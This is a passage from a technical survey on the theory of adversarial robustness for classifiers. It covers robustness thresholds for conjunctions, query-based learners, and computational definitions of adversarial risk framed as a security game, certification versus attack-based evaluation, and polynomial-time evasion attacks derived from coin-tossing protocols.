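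### Smooth distributions

A distribution D is *α-log-Lipschitz* if flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by a factor of at most α:

|ln D(x) − ln D(x')| ≤ ln α whenever x and x' differ in one bit.

The uniform distribution has α = 1. A larger α allows some dependence between the bits, but each bit must still take each value with probability at least η = 1/(1 + α), given any values of the other bits. This rules out duplicated bits and, for any fixed α, the nearly constant bits in the general proof.

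Under these distributions, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn monotone conjunctions robustly if the budget b is at most a constant times log n. If b grows faster than log n, no polynomial number is enough, even under the uniform distribution. Gourdeau calls such a cutoff a *robustness threshold*.

### Why larger budgets defeat the learner

Let c₁ and c₂ be monotone conjunctions of 2b variables each, with no variable in common, and let the inputs be uniformly random. Each concept outputs 1 on a fraction 1/4^b of the inputs. A sample much smaller than 4^b probably contains only negative examples, which fit both concepts.

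The attacker can still reach strings on which the concepts disagree. At least half of all inputs have b or more 1s among the 2b variables of c₂, and on these inputs the attacker can make c₂ true by setting the remaining variables to 1. These flips do not touch the variables of c₁, which almost always stays false. The two concepts therefore have an error-region risk of about 1/2 or more against each other. As in the two-bit proof, if a coin toss chooses the target concept, any hypothesis has an average risk of at least half this amount.

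For n = 1,000 and b = 10, 363,000 examples are all negative under both concepts with probability just over 1/2. Any learner given this many examples therefore has an expected risk of at least 1/8 for one of the two concepts. Without an attacker, about 14,000 examples are enough for an ordinary risk of 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, by the counting bound from the start of the report. If b rises to 32, or about √n, even 6 × 10^18 examples are too few for robust learning.

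The 2019 paper proved that no polynomial number of examples is enough. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) showed how the number depends on the budget. For any constant κ below 2, a learner needs at least 2^(κb) examples once b and n are large enough. This bound is n^κ, a polynomial, when b = log₂ n, but it exceeds every polynomial when b grows faster than log n. It also applies to any class that contains the monotone conjunctions, such as linear classifiers.

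This limit differs in kind from the concentration bounds of Diochnos and colleagues, which show that about √n flips are enough to exploit the errors of any classifier with a constant error rate. Those bounds do not apply to a classifier without errors, such as the conjunction c, which belongs to the class. But far fewer than √n flips are enough to make it infeasible to find a good approximation to c.

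### Why logarithmic budgets do not

The learner for smaller budgets is FIND-S, which starts with the conjunction of all variables and drops those that positive examples rule out. Its hypothesis h contains all the variables of the target c and may contain extra ones, so h can only be wrong by outputting 0 on a string whose true label is 1. The proof treats short and long targets separately.

**Short targets.** Suppose that c has l variables. An extra variable disappears from the hypothesis as soon as the sample contains a positive example in which it is 0. A random example has this property with probability at least η^(l+1), so

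m ≥ ln(n/δ) / η^(l+1)

examples are enough to remove all the extra variables with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner then has c exactly, and its error-region risk is 0 at any budget. If l is at most a constant times log n, this number of examples is polynomial in n.

When l is large, FIND-S may not find c, but the attacker can rarely exploit its errors. To cause an error, the attacker must make c output 1 by changing every variable of c that is 0 to 1. A random input has at least ηl such variables on average, and by a concentration inequality it has fewer than ηl/2 with probability at most ε once l ≥ (8/η²)·ln(1/ε). So if b < ηl/2, the attacker fails on all but at most a fraction ε of inputs.

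When b is of order log n, every target falls into one of these two cases. With n = 1,000, b = 10 and uniform inputs, the attacker can make a conjunction of 30 variables true on fewer than 5 per cent of inputs. Targets with at most 29 variables take about 12 billion examples to learn exactly with 99 per cent confidence. The number of examples needed for a robust risk of 5 per cent is therefore between 363,000 and 12 billion, far above the 14,000 needed for ordinary learning.

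### Parities, majorities and decision lists

Some classes that seem more fragile than conjunctions, such as parities, are easier to learn robustly. Flipping one relevant bit always changes a parity function's output, but under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution, two different parities over the same bits disagree with probability at least 1/(1 + α). A proper learner whose ordinary risk is below this bound must therefore have found the target c exactly, so parities are efficiently robustly learnable at every budget. Two different long conjunctions may rarely disagree on random data, so low ordinary risk doesn't guarantee that the learner has found the target.

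Gourdeau also shows that *majority functions*, which output the most common value among a chosen odd number of bits, are exactly learnable under the uniform distribution. Each chosen bit has a correlation of at least √(2/(πn)) with the output, while every other bit has a correlation of 0, so on the order of n·log(n/δ) examples are enough to identify the chosen bits.

The 2022 paper extends the logarithmic result to *k-decision lists*, which are sequences of rules of the form "if this condition holds, output this label". Each condition involves at most k bits, and the first condition that holds decides the output. For every fixed k, k-decision lists are efficiently learnable under log-Lipschitz distributions at a budget of log n.

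The proof bounds how much the error region can grow when the attacker can flip log n bits. Gourdeau and colleagues write the region as a union of sets, each containing the strings that satisfy a list of clauses with at most k bits per clause. If a list has many clauses with no bits in common, a random input probably violates more of them than the attacker can repair. If it has only a few, fixing the values of their bits leaves clauses with at most k − 1 bits, and the argument repeats on these. An ordinary PAC learner is therefore also a robust one if its ordinary risk is low enough, and a polynomial number of examples is enough to get it that low.

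The polynomial's degree in 1/ε is of order 8^k·(1 + α)^(2k²), which is 16,384 for k = 2 under the uniform distribution, before any constant factor. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that a learner designed for robustness might need far fewer examples. They also ask whether every sample-efficient PAC learner is robust at a budget of log n under the uniform distribution. Their results for the classes they had studied by 2022 all suggested that the answer is yes, but they had no general proof, and they named linear classifiers as the natural next case.

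### Learners that can ask for labels

The impossibility results assume that the learner receives only random examples. A *membership query* lets it ask for the true label of any string it chooses. In the two-bit example, the learner can identify the true concept by querying a single string that starts with 10.

Membership queries also make monotone conjunctions easy to learn robustly. The string of all 1s is always a positive example of the target conjunction c. For each of the n bits, the learner asks for the label of this string with only that bit changed to 0, and the bit belongs to c exactly when the label is 0. After n queries the learner knows c, so its error-region risk is 0 for every distribution and every budget.

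In practice, someone has to answer the learner's membership queries. Baum and Lang found in 1992 that people often could not make sense of the images of handwritten characters that a learning algorithm generated for them to label. In 2013, Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade therefore proposed *local* membership queries, which restrict the learner to querying strings near its training examples.

In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) proved that local queries do not raise the threshold for general conjunctions, in which a variable may appear negated, as in "x1 AND NOT x2". Under the uniform distribution, 2^b random examples together with 2^(b−1) local queries are not enough. The proof again uses two conjunctions over separate sets of 2b variables, but each variable may now be negated, which gives 2^(4b) possible pairs. A negative answer rules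 out at most 2^(2b+1) of these pairs, so most remain possible when b is large.

The bound holds for any query radius, so restricting queries to nearby strings is not the main obstacle. With negations allowed, the learner no longer starts with a known positive example and has to search for one among 4^b patterns. This proof does not work for monotone conjunctions, because each set of variables gives only one monotone conjunction. The paper left open whether local membership queries help for this class.

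### Checking a whole ball at once

The same paper introduced a stronger kind of help, the *local equivalence query*. The learner submits a hypothesis h and a training input x. The oracle reports whether h and c agree everywhere within distance λ of x and, if not, returns a string on which they differ.

If λ is smaller than b, distribution-free learning remains impossible. Suppose the data consist only of the all-0s string, and c is the AND of either the first b bits or the first b + 1 bits. Both concepts output 0 on every string within distance λ, so no query can distinguish them. But the attacker can set the first b bits to 1, producing a string on which the two concepts disagree.

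If λ = b, the learner can check exactly the region that the attacker can reach, and many classes become learnable for every distribution. For monotone conjunctions, the learner starts with the conjunction of all n variables and submits its hypothesis at each training input in turn. Every string that the oracle returns has true label 1, so the learner can drop all the variables that are 0 in it. The oracle returns at most n strings, and later changes to the hypothesis never introduce errors near an input that has already passed. For 20 bits, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner needs 370 examples, the same as without an attacker, and at most 390 queries, whatever the budget.

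*Halfspaces* (linear classifiers) are harder. For real-valued inputs and an l2 budget, on the order of (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, but the number of queries may be unbounded. Even in one dimension, where c switches from 0 to 1 at some point on a line, the oracle can keep returning points closer and closer to the switch, and the learner never locates it exactly. Gourdeau and colleagues avoid this by limiting the attacker's precision, so that an attack counts only if h and c disagree throughout a ball of radius τ around x'. On the interval from 0 to 1 with τ = 0.001, the best learner makes at most eight mistakes before the oracle runs out of valid counterexamples. For halfspaces in general, the bound on queries per training example is B²/τ², where B is an upper bound on the length of perturbed inputs.

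An oracle of this kind needs access to the true labels of perturbed inputs and must find any point in the ball where the hypothesis disagrees with them. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that a simulated attacker could serve as an imperfect substitute in a form of adversarial training.

### Why every VC class is learnable under the other definition

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable for all distributions under corrupted-instance risk. Their bound on the number of examples can be exponential in the VC dimension, while the 2026 bounds are linear in it. These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the two guarantees require different labels on perturbed inputs.

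When the original label is the target, a training example (x, y) means that every x' in the ball around x should receive the label y. The learner can therefore check a hypothesis against all attacks on its training data without an oracle for c. Gourdeau points out that the 2019 proof relies on this, because it adds the perturbed inputs to the sample with the original labels. Under error-region risk, the correct label of x' is c(x'), which the learner may not be able to determine from the sample.

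The corrupted-instance guarantee is also relative to the best hypothesis in the class. In the two-bit example, one flip always changes the output of c₁, and the same is true of c₂. Each function therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 against itself and, because the two agree on the data, against the other. The lowest risk within the pair is 1, so every hypothesis satisfies a guarantee of at most 1 + ε.

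In other cases the guarantee is nontrivial but weaker. In the earlier example where every input is 000 and c is the first bit, a learner can satisfy it by outputting the constant function 0, even though that function's error-region risk is 1.

The two theories come together when the attacker can rarely change the true label. Let t be the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the true label of a random input. This is the corrupted-instance risk of c against itself, so the benchmark is at most t, and the learner can achieve a corrupted-instance risk of at most t + ε. The two risks differ by at most t, which gives

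ER_b(h, c) ≤ 2t + ε.

So every VC class is also learnable under error-region risk when t = 0. With uniform inputs and 10 flips, t is about 0.05 for a conjunction of 30 variables, so the bound is about 0.10 + ε. For a conjunction of two variables, t is 1 and the bound is useless, although FIND-S can learn that conjunction exactly from 93 examples when n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01.

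## Defining risk against polynomial-time attackers

The definitions of risk so far are *existential*, meaning that they count an input as a failure whenever a successful x' exists within the budget, however hard it is to find.

### A flaw that exists but is hard to find

Suppose an input has 3n + 1 bits. The first 2n + 1 bits are copies of the label, which is a fair coin toss, and the last n bits are random. The true concept c is the majority of the first 2n + 1 bits. The attacker may flip n bits, which is one too few to change the majority, so truth proximity holds.

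The learner finds the majority rule, picks a random n-bit string s during training, and outputs a hypothesis h that follows the rule except on inputs ending in s, which h mislabels. The ordinary risk is 2^(−n). But an attacker who knows s can make any input end in s with at most n bit flips, so the adversarial risk is 1.

An attacker who does not know s has to guess it. Each query to h tests one candidate, and the submitted x' can contain one more guess, so q queries give a success probability of (q + 1)/2^n. With n = 128 and 2^60 queries (about 10^18), the probability is about 3 × 10^(−21). Under the existential definition h fails on every input, but an attacker who has to guess s with a realistic number of queries will almost certainly not find a failure.

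### The security game

Garg and colleagues gave a definition that counts only the attacks a given kind of attacker can carry out. They modeled it on definitions in cryptography, where theorists define security through a game between an attacker and a *challenger* who follows fixed rules. In the game for digital signatures, for instance, the attacker can request signatures on messages of its choice and wins by producing a valid signature on any other message.

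The game for robust learning involves a learner L, a distribution D_n over labelled inputs of length n, a sample size m(n) and a budget b(n).

1. The challenger draws m labelled examples from D_n and runs L on them to obtain h.
2. The challenger draws a new test example (x, y) from D_n and gives both x and y to the attacker.
3. The attacker can query h on any inputs and draw more examples from D_n. It then submits an input x'.

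The rule for winning depends on whether the attacker changed the input:

- If x' = x, the attacker wins when h(x) ≠ y.
- If x' ≠ x, the attacker wins when x' is within Hamming distance b of x, h(x') ≠ y and h(x') ≠ ⋆.

The *tamper-detection symbol* ⋆ is an extra output that h uses to reject an input as manipulated instead of labelling it. Since ⋆ is not a label, h(x') ≠ y holds whenever h(x') = ⋆. Without the condition h(x') ≠ ⋆, the attacker would win even when h detected the manipulation.

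The condition h(x') ≠ ⋆ must not apply to unchanged inputs, because rejecting a genuine input is an error. Suppose that h labels 96 per cent of genuine inputs correctly, mislabels 1 per cent and rejects 3 per cent, and that it detects every manipulation. Its ordinary risk is 4 per cent. If the attacker always needed h(x') ≠ ⋆ to win, it could win only on the 1 per cent that h mislabels, so the adversarial risk would be lower than the ordinary risk. A classifier that rejected everything would have an adversarial risk of 0. If the condition applies only to changed inputs, the attacker can win by returning a rejected input unchanged, so the adversarial risk is 4 per cent for h and 100 per cent for the classifier that rejects everything.

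Some systems cannot reject suspicious inputs. Garg and colleagues mention traffic signs, where a system that has to act at once needs a label. The game also doesn't count a rejection as a success for the attacker, though an attacker may want to cause rejections, for example to block a rival's legitimate mail.

The condition h(x') ≠ y makes this a game about corrupted-instance risk. For error-region risk, the attacker would need h(x') ≠ c(x') instead.

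### From a game to a risk

The *adversarial risk* of L against a class 𝒜 of attackers is the highest winning probability that attackers in the class can reach or approach:

AdvRisk_𝒜(L) = sup Pr[A wins], over all attackers A in 𝒜.

The probability is over all the randomness in the game, including the training sample, the test example and any random choices by L or A. The risk of a fixed hypothesis h is the special case where the learner always outputs h.

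If the class contains only the attacker that returns x unchanged, the adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk. If it contains every attacker with budget b, the adversarial risk equals the existential risk, because an attacker with unlimited computation can win exactly when a winning x' exists within the budget. For a fixed h that never outputs ⋆, this risk, written AdvRisk_b(h), is the corrupted-instance risk.

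Attackers with limited computing power fall between these extremes. Garg and colleagues model them as *circuits*, which are networks of logic gates that take inputs of one fixed length. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and special oracle gates let the circuit query h and draw examples. AdvRisk_(b,s) is the risk against circuits of size at most s with budget b. It never decreases as s grows, and it never exceeds AdvRisk_b.

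### Computational risk

A learner has *computational risk* at most R(n) against budget b(n) if, for every polynomial s(n), there is a negligible function negl(n) with

AdvRisk_(b,s)(L) ≤ R(n) + negl(n).

The negligible function may depend on the polynomial. In the example with the secret string s, an attacker wins with probability (n³ + 1)/2^n if it makes n³ queries and (n^10 + 1)/2^n if it makes n^10. Both probabilities are negligible, so the learner has a computational risk of 0, although its existential risk is 1. The definition needs the extra term because even a single guess succeeds with probability 2^(−n).

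In the example, it matters that L picks s during the game, after the attacker has been chosen. An attacker has a separate circuit for each input length, so a circuit can contain any fixed information of polynomial length, even if nobody knows how to compute it. Since s is picked later, a circuit can have the right s built in only by luck. If the learner always used the same s for a given n, some small circuit would contain it, and the supremum would include that circuit, so the computational risk would be 1. Garg and colleagues' own examples, which use digital signatures, avoid this problem by generating new keys for every test input.

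### Asymptotic and concrete bounds

Computational risk is *asymptotic*, meaning it describes what happens as n grows and guarantees nothing about any particular n. For n from 2 to 58, n^10 is larger than 2^n, so an attacker with n^10 queries can try every possible s and always win. The computational risk is still 0, because the negligible term can be as large as necessary for small n. At n = 128, the same attacker's chance of winning is about 3 × 10^(−18).

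A *concrete* bound fixes n and s and requires AdvRisk_(b,s)(L) ≤ R, with no negligible term. Such a bound is more useful to someone choosing the length of s. At n = 40, an attacker who makes a million queries a second can try every string in 13 days.

Garg and colleagues called dropping the negligible term "a matter of style" in an earlier version of their paper. In the published version, they say the choice depends on the setting and do not recommend one form over the other. They keep the term because cryptographic proofs usually produce one. Such a proof shows how to turn a successful attacker into a method for breaking a cipher or signature scheme, and the definition of security for these schemes already allows a negligible chance of success.

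### The PAC version

The computational risk of L is an average over training samples, whereas a PAC guarantee accounts for unlucky samples separately. Garg and colleagues call L an (ε, δ) PAC learner against computationally bounded attackers if, with probability 1 − δ, it outputs a hypothesis with computational risk at most ε. The average risk of L is then at most ε + δ plus a negligible term, because L outputs a hypothesis with higher risk with probability at most δ, and that risk is at most 1.

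The converse can fail, because the attacker in the PAC version may depend on h. The learner in the example has a computational risk of 0 on average. But once it outputs h, the string s is fixed, and some small circuit with s built in defeats h every time. If we apply the PAC definition literally, this learner does not satisfy it for any ε below 1.

A weaker version avoids this by fixing the attacker before training. For each attacker of polynomial size, with probability 1 − δ, L must output a hypothesis against which that attacker wins with probability at most ε. By Markov's inequality, an average risk of R guarantees this with δ = R/ε, apart from a negligible term. For R = 0.001 and ε = 0.02, δ is 0.05.

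Garg and colleagues also use a single distribution for each n. The PAC results in earlier sections mostly require success on every distribution, so a computational counterpart would need the same guarantee for every D_n.

### What the attacker can see

The attacker in the game has only oracle access to h, also called *black-box* access. An attacker with *white-box* access also has the full description of h, such as the weights of a neural network. If h has polynomial size, a white-box attacker can compute the answers to its own queries, so it is at least as powerful as a black-box attacker.

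In the example, a white-box attacker always wins if the program for h contains s. The program can instead store f(s), where f is a *one-way function*, meaning that it is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Cryptographers routinely assume that such functions exist. The program applies f to the last n bits of each input and gives the wrong label if the result equals f(s). The attacker then has to find a string that f maps to f(s), which a polynomial-time attacker can do only with negligible probability. The computational risk is therefore 0 even against white-box attackers.

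Access to the true concept c also matters. Under the corrupted-instance condition, the attacker knows y and can check with one query whether a candidate x' wins. Under the error-region condition, it also needs c(x'), so Garg and colleagues suggest letting it query c. This can make the attacker much more powerful, because c may be hard to compute even when examples are easy to generate. For instance, if a sampler tosses a coin to choose y and lets x be an encryption of y, computing c means breaking the encryption.

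Mahloujifar and Mahmoody had already let the attacker query c in a 2018 definition, which they used for their polynomial-time attack on product distributions. Their definition applies to a whole classification problem rather than to one learner. A single attacker must raise the error rate to a target ρ for every h and c that disagree on at least a fraction μ of inputs. The budget limits only the average number of changes.

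| Definition or test | Computing time | Access to h | Access to true labels | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diochnos and colleagues | Unlimited | Full | Full | Per input |
| Mahloujifar and Mahmoody | Polynomial | Queries | Queries to c | Average |
| Garg and colleagues | Polynomial | Queries | Labels of x and of new examples | Per input |
| *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* | No formal limit | Full, including the defence mechanism | Label of x | Per input |

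Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that an attack works with only black-box access, which is a stronger result than proving that it works with full access to the classifier. A proof that a classifier is secure is weaker if it assumes the attacker has only black-box access, because somebody may steal or publish the classifier.

Some recent work removes the budget. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) lets the attacker submit any input, whether or not it is close to a natural one.

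### Proving that a claim is false

If L runs in polynomial time and D_n is easy to sample, the challenger can carry out its whole part of the game efficiently. Computational robustness is then *falsifiable*, in a sense Naor introduced in 2003. An attacker who can beat the claimed risk can prove it by playing the game repeatedly and winning more often than that risk allows.

Suppose a developer claims a risk of at most 1 per cent, but an attacker wins 5 per cent of the time, or about 50 times in 1,000 rounds. If the claim were true, the chance of at least 50 wins would be less than one in 10^18. When the attacker's winning probability exceeds the claim by g, on the order of 1/g² rounds are enough to expose the difference. That number is polynomial if g is at least the inverse of some polynomial. If g is negligible, the attacker might need more rounds than anyone could play, but the definition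 permits a negligible excess.

Each round begins with a new training run, which would take a lot of compute for a large neural network. To test a claim about one trained h, the challenger can keep h fixed and draw only new test examples.

Claims about existential risk are not always falsifiable in this way. A developer could claim that the classifier with the secret string s has an existential risk of 0. The true value is 1, but a polynomial-time critic who does not know s has only a negligible chance of producing even one failure. The success condition also affects whether the challenger can check an attack efficiently. Under the corrupted-instance condition, the challenger compares h(x') with the y it drew. Under the error-region condition, it must find c(x'), which it cannot do efficiently in the encryption example.

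The game can refute a claim of robustness but cannot confirm one, however many attackers lose, because a better attacker may exist.

### Attacks and certificates

In practice, developers measure robustness in two ways. They can run an attack on a set of test inputs and count how often it succeeds. They can also use a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that no x' within the budget changes the correct prediction. An input for which the proof succeeds is *certified*. Apart from sampling error,

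share successfully attacked ≤ AdvRisk_(b,s)(h) ≤ AdvRisk_b(h) ≤ 1 − share certified,

where s is at least the size of the attack and the attackers in the class have the same access to h. The share attacked includes inputs that h mislabels without any perturbation.

The two kinds of evidence also support different claims. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* points out that one counterexample refutes a certificate, since a certificate rules out every successful x' for a particular input. But a reported robust accuracy of 70 per cent already allows for failures on 30 per cent of inputs, so one more adversarial example doesn't refute it.

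The lower bound on adversarial risk depends on the quality of the attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a fast form of adversarial training. The network classified 51.31 per cent of test images correctly against 50 steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, but only 42.43 per cent against AutoAttack, which combines several complementary attacks. The stronger attack thus raised the lower bound from 48.69 to 57.57 per cent.

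Comparing white-box and black-box results can expose a weak attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack finds more errors, the white-box attack must have missed errors it could have found. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, checks for large discrepancies between the two before its main evaluation.

A verifier looks for the smallest margin, anywhere in the ball, between the network's score for the correct class and its highest score for any other class. If this minimum is above zero, no attack within the budget can succeed. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*), so many verifiers compute a lower bound instead.

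One simple way to get such a bound is *interval bound propagation*, which computes a range of possible values for each unit in the network, layer by layer. These ranges can be much too wide. Suppose that a pixel x lies between 0 and 1, two units u and v both copy it, and the margin is 0.5 + u − v. The true margin is always 0.5 because u and v are equal. But interval propagation treats u and v as independent and gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5, so it cannot certify the input even though the input is safe. Slower verifiers split the problem into smaller cases until the bounds are tight enough, which can take exponential time.

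Melis and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 and tested them at a budget of 8/255. They trained the first adversarially. For the second they used *certified training*, which rewards a network for having good interval bounds, and also trained it to imitate the first. The table gives the percentage of test images that passed each test, and the range these results imply for the existential risk.

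| Training | Correct without attack | Correct under AutoAttack | Certified | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 | 58.01 to about 100 |
| Certified | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 63.31 to 64.16 |

For the second network, the bounds are less than one percentage point apart. The first network resisted AutoAttack on more images, but its existential risk could be anywhere from about 6 points lower to more than 35 points higher than the second network's.

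The certified figure of about 0 comes from only ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within a time limit of 1,000 seconds. If those ten were a random sample, the share of images it could certify within the limit might be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That would lower the upper end of the first range to 74 per cent, which still leaves a gap of 16 points.

On about 42 per cent of test images, then, the adversarially trained network resisted AutoAttack but probably has no certificate in most cases. For some of these images, there may be no successful x', and the verifier is too weak or too slow to prove it. For others, a better attack might find a successful x' quickly. For still others, a successful x' may exist, but no feasible search would find it, as with the secret string. These last images raise the existential risk but not the risk against realistic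 attackers.

An ordinary certificate cannot cover such images because it must rule out every x' that exists. Garg and colleagues therefore suggest developing certificates against only computationally bounded attackers, which might give better bounds for already-trained networks.

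## Where polynomial-time attackers do almost as well as unbounded ones

For one large family of distributions, the gap between polynomial-time and unbounded attackers is much smaller than in the secret-string example, where the existential risk is 1 and the computational risk is 0. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved in 2018 that if the parts of an input are independent and the budget limits how many parts change, a polynomial-time attacker can find errors by changing a small share of a long input.

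### The theorem

Each test input comes from a product distribution, so its n blocks are independent but may have different distributions. Hamming distance counts the blocks the attacker changes, however large each change is.

The theorem uses the 2018 definition from the previous section, in which one attacker must raise the error rate from μ to ρ whatever h and c are. The average budget this takes is the problem's *μ-to-ρ evasion robustness*, or its *computational* evasion robustness if the attacker must run in polynomial time. The attacker can query h and c and draw new inputs from the distribution. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved that for every product distribution with Hamming distance, the computational evasion robustness is at most

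b = (2/μ)·√(n·ln(2/(1 − ρ))).

The bound depends only on the classifier's error rate, so it applies to every learner. The same paper has a parallel result for training data. A polynomial-time attacker can make a chosen failure of the learner almost certain by replacing about √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones.

### How the attack works

The attacker goes through the blocks in order and decides whether to change each one before looking at the next. It tracks a, the probability that the input will land in the error region if the settled blocks stay fixed and the rest are random. This probability starts at μ and, after the last block, is 1 if the attack has succeeded and 0 if it has failed.

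The attacker cannot compute a exactly, but it can estimate it. It draws many random completions of the settled blocks, queries h and c on each, and counts how often they disagree. With a threshold τ, the rules for each block are:

1. If some value of the block would raise a by at least τ, use the best value found.
2. Otherwise, if the block's actual value would lower a by at least τ, replace it with the best value found.
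3. Otherwise, leave the block alone.

For example, let x be three random bits, let the error region be the four strings with at least two 1s, and let τ = 0.3. For the input 010, a starts at 0.5. The first bit lowers it to 0.25 and the second raises it back to 0.5. Both changes are smaller than τ, so the attacker leaves these bits unchanged. Setting the third bit to 1 would raise a to 1, so the attacker sets it and reaches 011. For the input 000, the first two bits lower a to 0.25 and then to 0. Each loss is smaller than τ, so the attacker changes nothing and fails. Over all eight inputs, the attack raises the risk from 1/2 to 3/4 and changes a quarter of a bit on average.

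### Why about √n changes are enough

If the attacker never intervened, *a* would be a *martingale*, meaning its average next value always equals its current value. This fact bounds both the number of changes and the chance of failure.

Each change leaves a at least τ higher than doing nothing would, because it either gains τ or prevents a loss of τ. Since a can rise by at most 1 − μ in total, the average number of changes is at most (1 − μ)/τ, which falls as the threshold τ grows.

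But a large threshold also makes failure more likely. The changed blocks never lower a, so the attack fails only if the unchanged blocks together lower it by μ. Each unchanged block moves a by less than τ, and on average these movements do not lower it. A sum of n such random steps typically strays about τ√n from its average, so τ has to be somewhat smaller than μ/√n. More precisely, *Azuma's inequality*, a standard bound for martingales, limits the probability of failure to e^(−μ²/(2nτ²)). Setting this equal to 1 − ρ and solving for τ gives an average budget of

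((1 − μ)/μ)·√(2n·ln(1/(1 − ρ))).

The larger constants in the theorem leave room for errors in the estimates of a.

### The numbers

For n = 1,000,000, μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the theorem gives about 34,600 changes on average, or 3.5 per cent of the blocks. If the attacker knew a exactly, the same attack would need at most 19,300. For uniformly random bits, the isoperimetric bound implies that an unbounded attacker needs at most about 1,280 flips on any input and about 510 on average.

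The gap is wide because the theorem's budget grows in proportion to 1/μ, while the unbounded attacker's budget grows only like √ln(1/μ). For μ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.99, the theorem gives a budget of about 460√n changes. This exceeds n until n passes about 212,000, so the bound is trivial for smaller inputs. At n = 1,000,000 the budget is 460,000 changes, only slightly fewer than the 500,000 flips needed on average to overwrite a uniformly random bit string with one known error.

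The attack is also slow. Its running time in the proof is of order n^12·ℓ/(μ(1 − ρ))^5, where ℓ is the number of bits in a block. For n = 1,000, the factor n^12 alone is 10^36. A cruder version would still be slow, because in the example with a million blocks, τ is about 0.00003, and estimating a probability that precisely takes roughly a billion samples for each block.

### The origin in coin tossing

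The method comes from cryptography. In a *coin-tossing protocol*, n parties who do not trust each other generate a random bit together. Each party broadcasts a message, and a fixed function of all the messages determines the bit. An attacker who takes over some of the parties tries to bias the bit. If the messages are the blocks of an input and the bit is 1 when h is wrong, forcing the bit to 1 means finding an adversarial example.

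In 2018 Kalai, Komargodski and Raz showed that an attacker can almost fix the bit by corrupting about √n parties. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody could not use this attack directly, because it takes exponential time for messages longer than one bit and does not let the attacker choose which way to bias the result. The attacker cannot choose the direction because it has to pick a party before seeing its message. Suppose each of a million parties picks a random number from 1 to 1,000,000, and the result is 1 if nobody picks 7. The chance of this is about 36.79 per cent. An attacker who corrupts 1,000 parties without seeing their messages first raises it only to about 36.82 per cent. An attacker who sees each message first can replace every 7, which takes one change on average.

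Goldwasser, Kalai and Park introduced attackers of the second kind in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015). They proved that no one-round protocol can withstand many more than √n such corruptions, but their attacker needed exponential time. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adopted this model because an evasion attacker also sees the input before changing it. They based their attack on a simpler one that Kalai and colleagues had designed for one-bit messages.

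Haitner and Karidi-Heller's *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020) later extended the √n limit for blind attackers to protocols in which parties may speak more than once. Their attacker still cannot choose the direction, so the result does not help an attacker who wants h to be wrong.

### Computational concentration of measure

*Computational concentration* is concentration of measure with an efficient algorithm that finds a nearby point in the target set from most starting points. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody left open whether this was possible for small sets. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) solved the problem for product distributions.

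Their algorithm, MUCIO, measures changes in a by ratio instead of by difference. It intervenes when a block could multiply a by at least e^λ, or when the block's actual value would divide a by at least e^λ. In the three-bit example with e^λ = 2.5, the attack no longer fails on the input 000. The first bit only halves a, so the attacker leaves it. The second would reduce a to 0, so the attacker changes it to 1, then does the same with the third, producing 011. The attack now succeeds on all eight inputs with an average of 5/8 changes per input, the minimum possible.

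To count the changes in general, we can follow ln(1/a), which starts at ln(1/μ) and ends at 0. Each change is worth at least λ on this scale, while random variation raises ln(1/a) by at most λ²/2 per block on average. The average number of changes is therefore at most ln(1/μ)/λ + nλ/2. The best choice of λ makes the two terms equal, which gives

√(2n·ln(1/μ)).

For n = 1,000,000 and μ = 0.1, this is about 2,150 changes instead of 34,600, and the attack succeeds almost always instead of 90 per cent of the time. In practice the attacker has to give up if the value of a becomes too small to estimate by sampling, but Etesami and colleagues showed that this rarely happens.

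They also bounded the number of changes to each input. By their tail bound, a cap of 2·√(n·ln(1/(μγ))) changes is enough for an adversarial risk of about 1 − γ. This cap is exactly twice the existential bound given earlier for product distributions.

*Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions* (Etesami, Gao and colleagues, 2021) removed the remaining factor for uniformly random bits. At each bit, the attacker compares keeping the bit with k changes left against flipping it with k − 1 left. It estimates *a* for both choices and uses the known growth of Hamming balls to predict which is more likely to lead to an error. When μ equals the probability of a Hamming ball, a polynomial-time attacker can get arbitrarily close to the risk that Harper's theorem guarantees, at every budget.

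The table compares the results for n = 1,000,000 and μ = 0.1.

| Attacker | Inputs | Adversarial risk reached | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, polynomial-time | Any product distribution | 0.9 | 34,600 on average |
| Etesami and colleagues, 2019, polynomial-time | Any product distribution | Almost 1 | 2,150 on average |
| Etesami and colleagues, 2019, polynomial-time | Any product distribution | 0.9 | 4,300 per input |
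| Unbounded | Any product distribution | 0.9 | 2,150 per input |
| Etesami and colleagues, 2021, polynomial-time | Uniform bits | 0.9 | 1,280 per input |
| Unbounded | Uniform bits | 0.9 | 1,280 per input |

The 2021 paper also covers budgets much smaller than √n. On any product distribution, an attacker with k changes can raise the risk by nearly

(1 − (1 − μ/√n)^k)·(1 − e^(−2) − μ).

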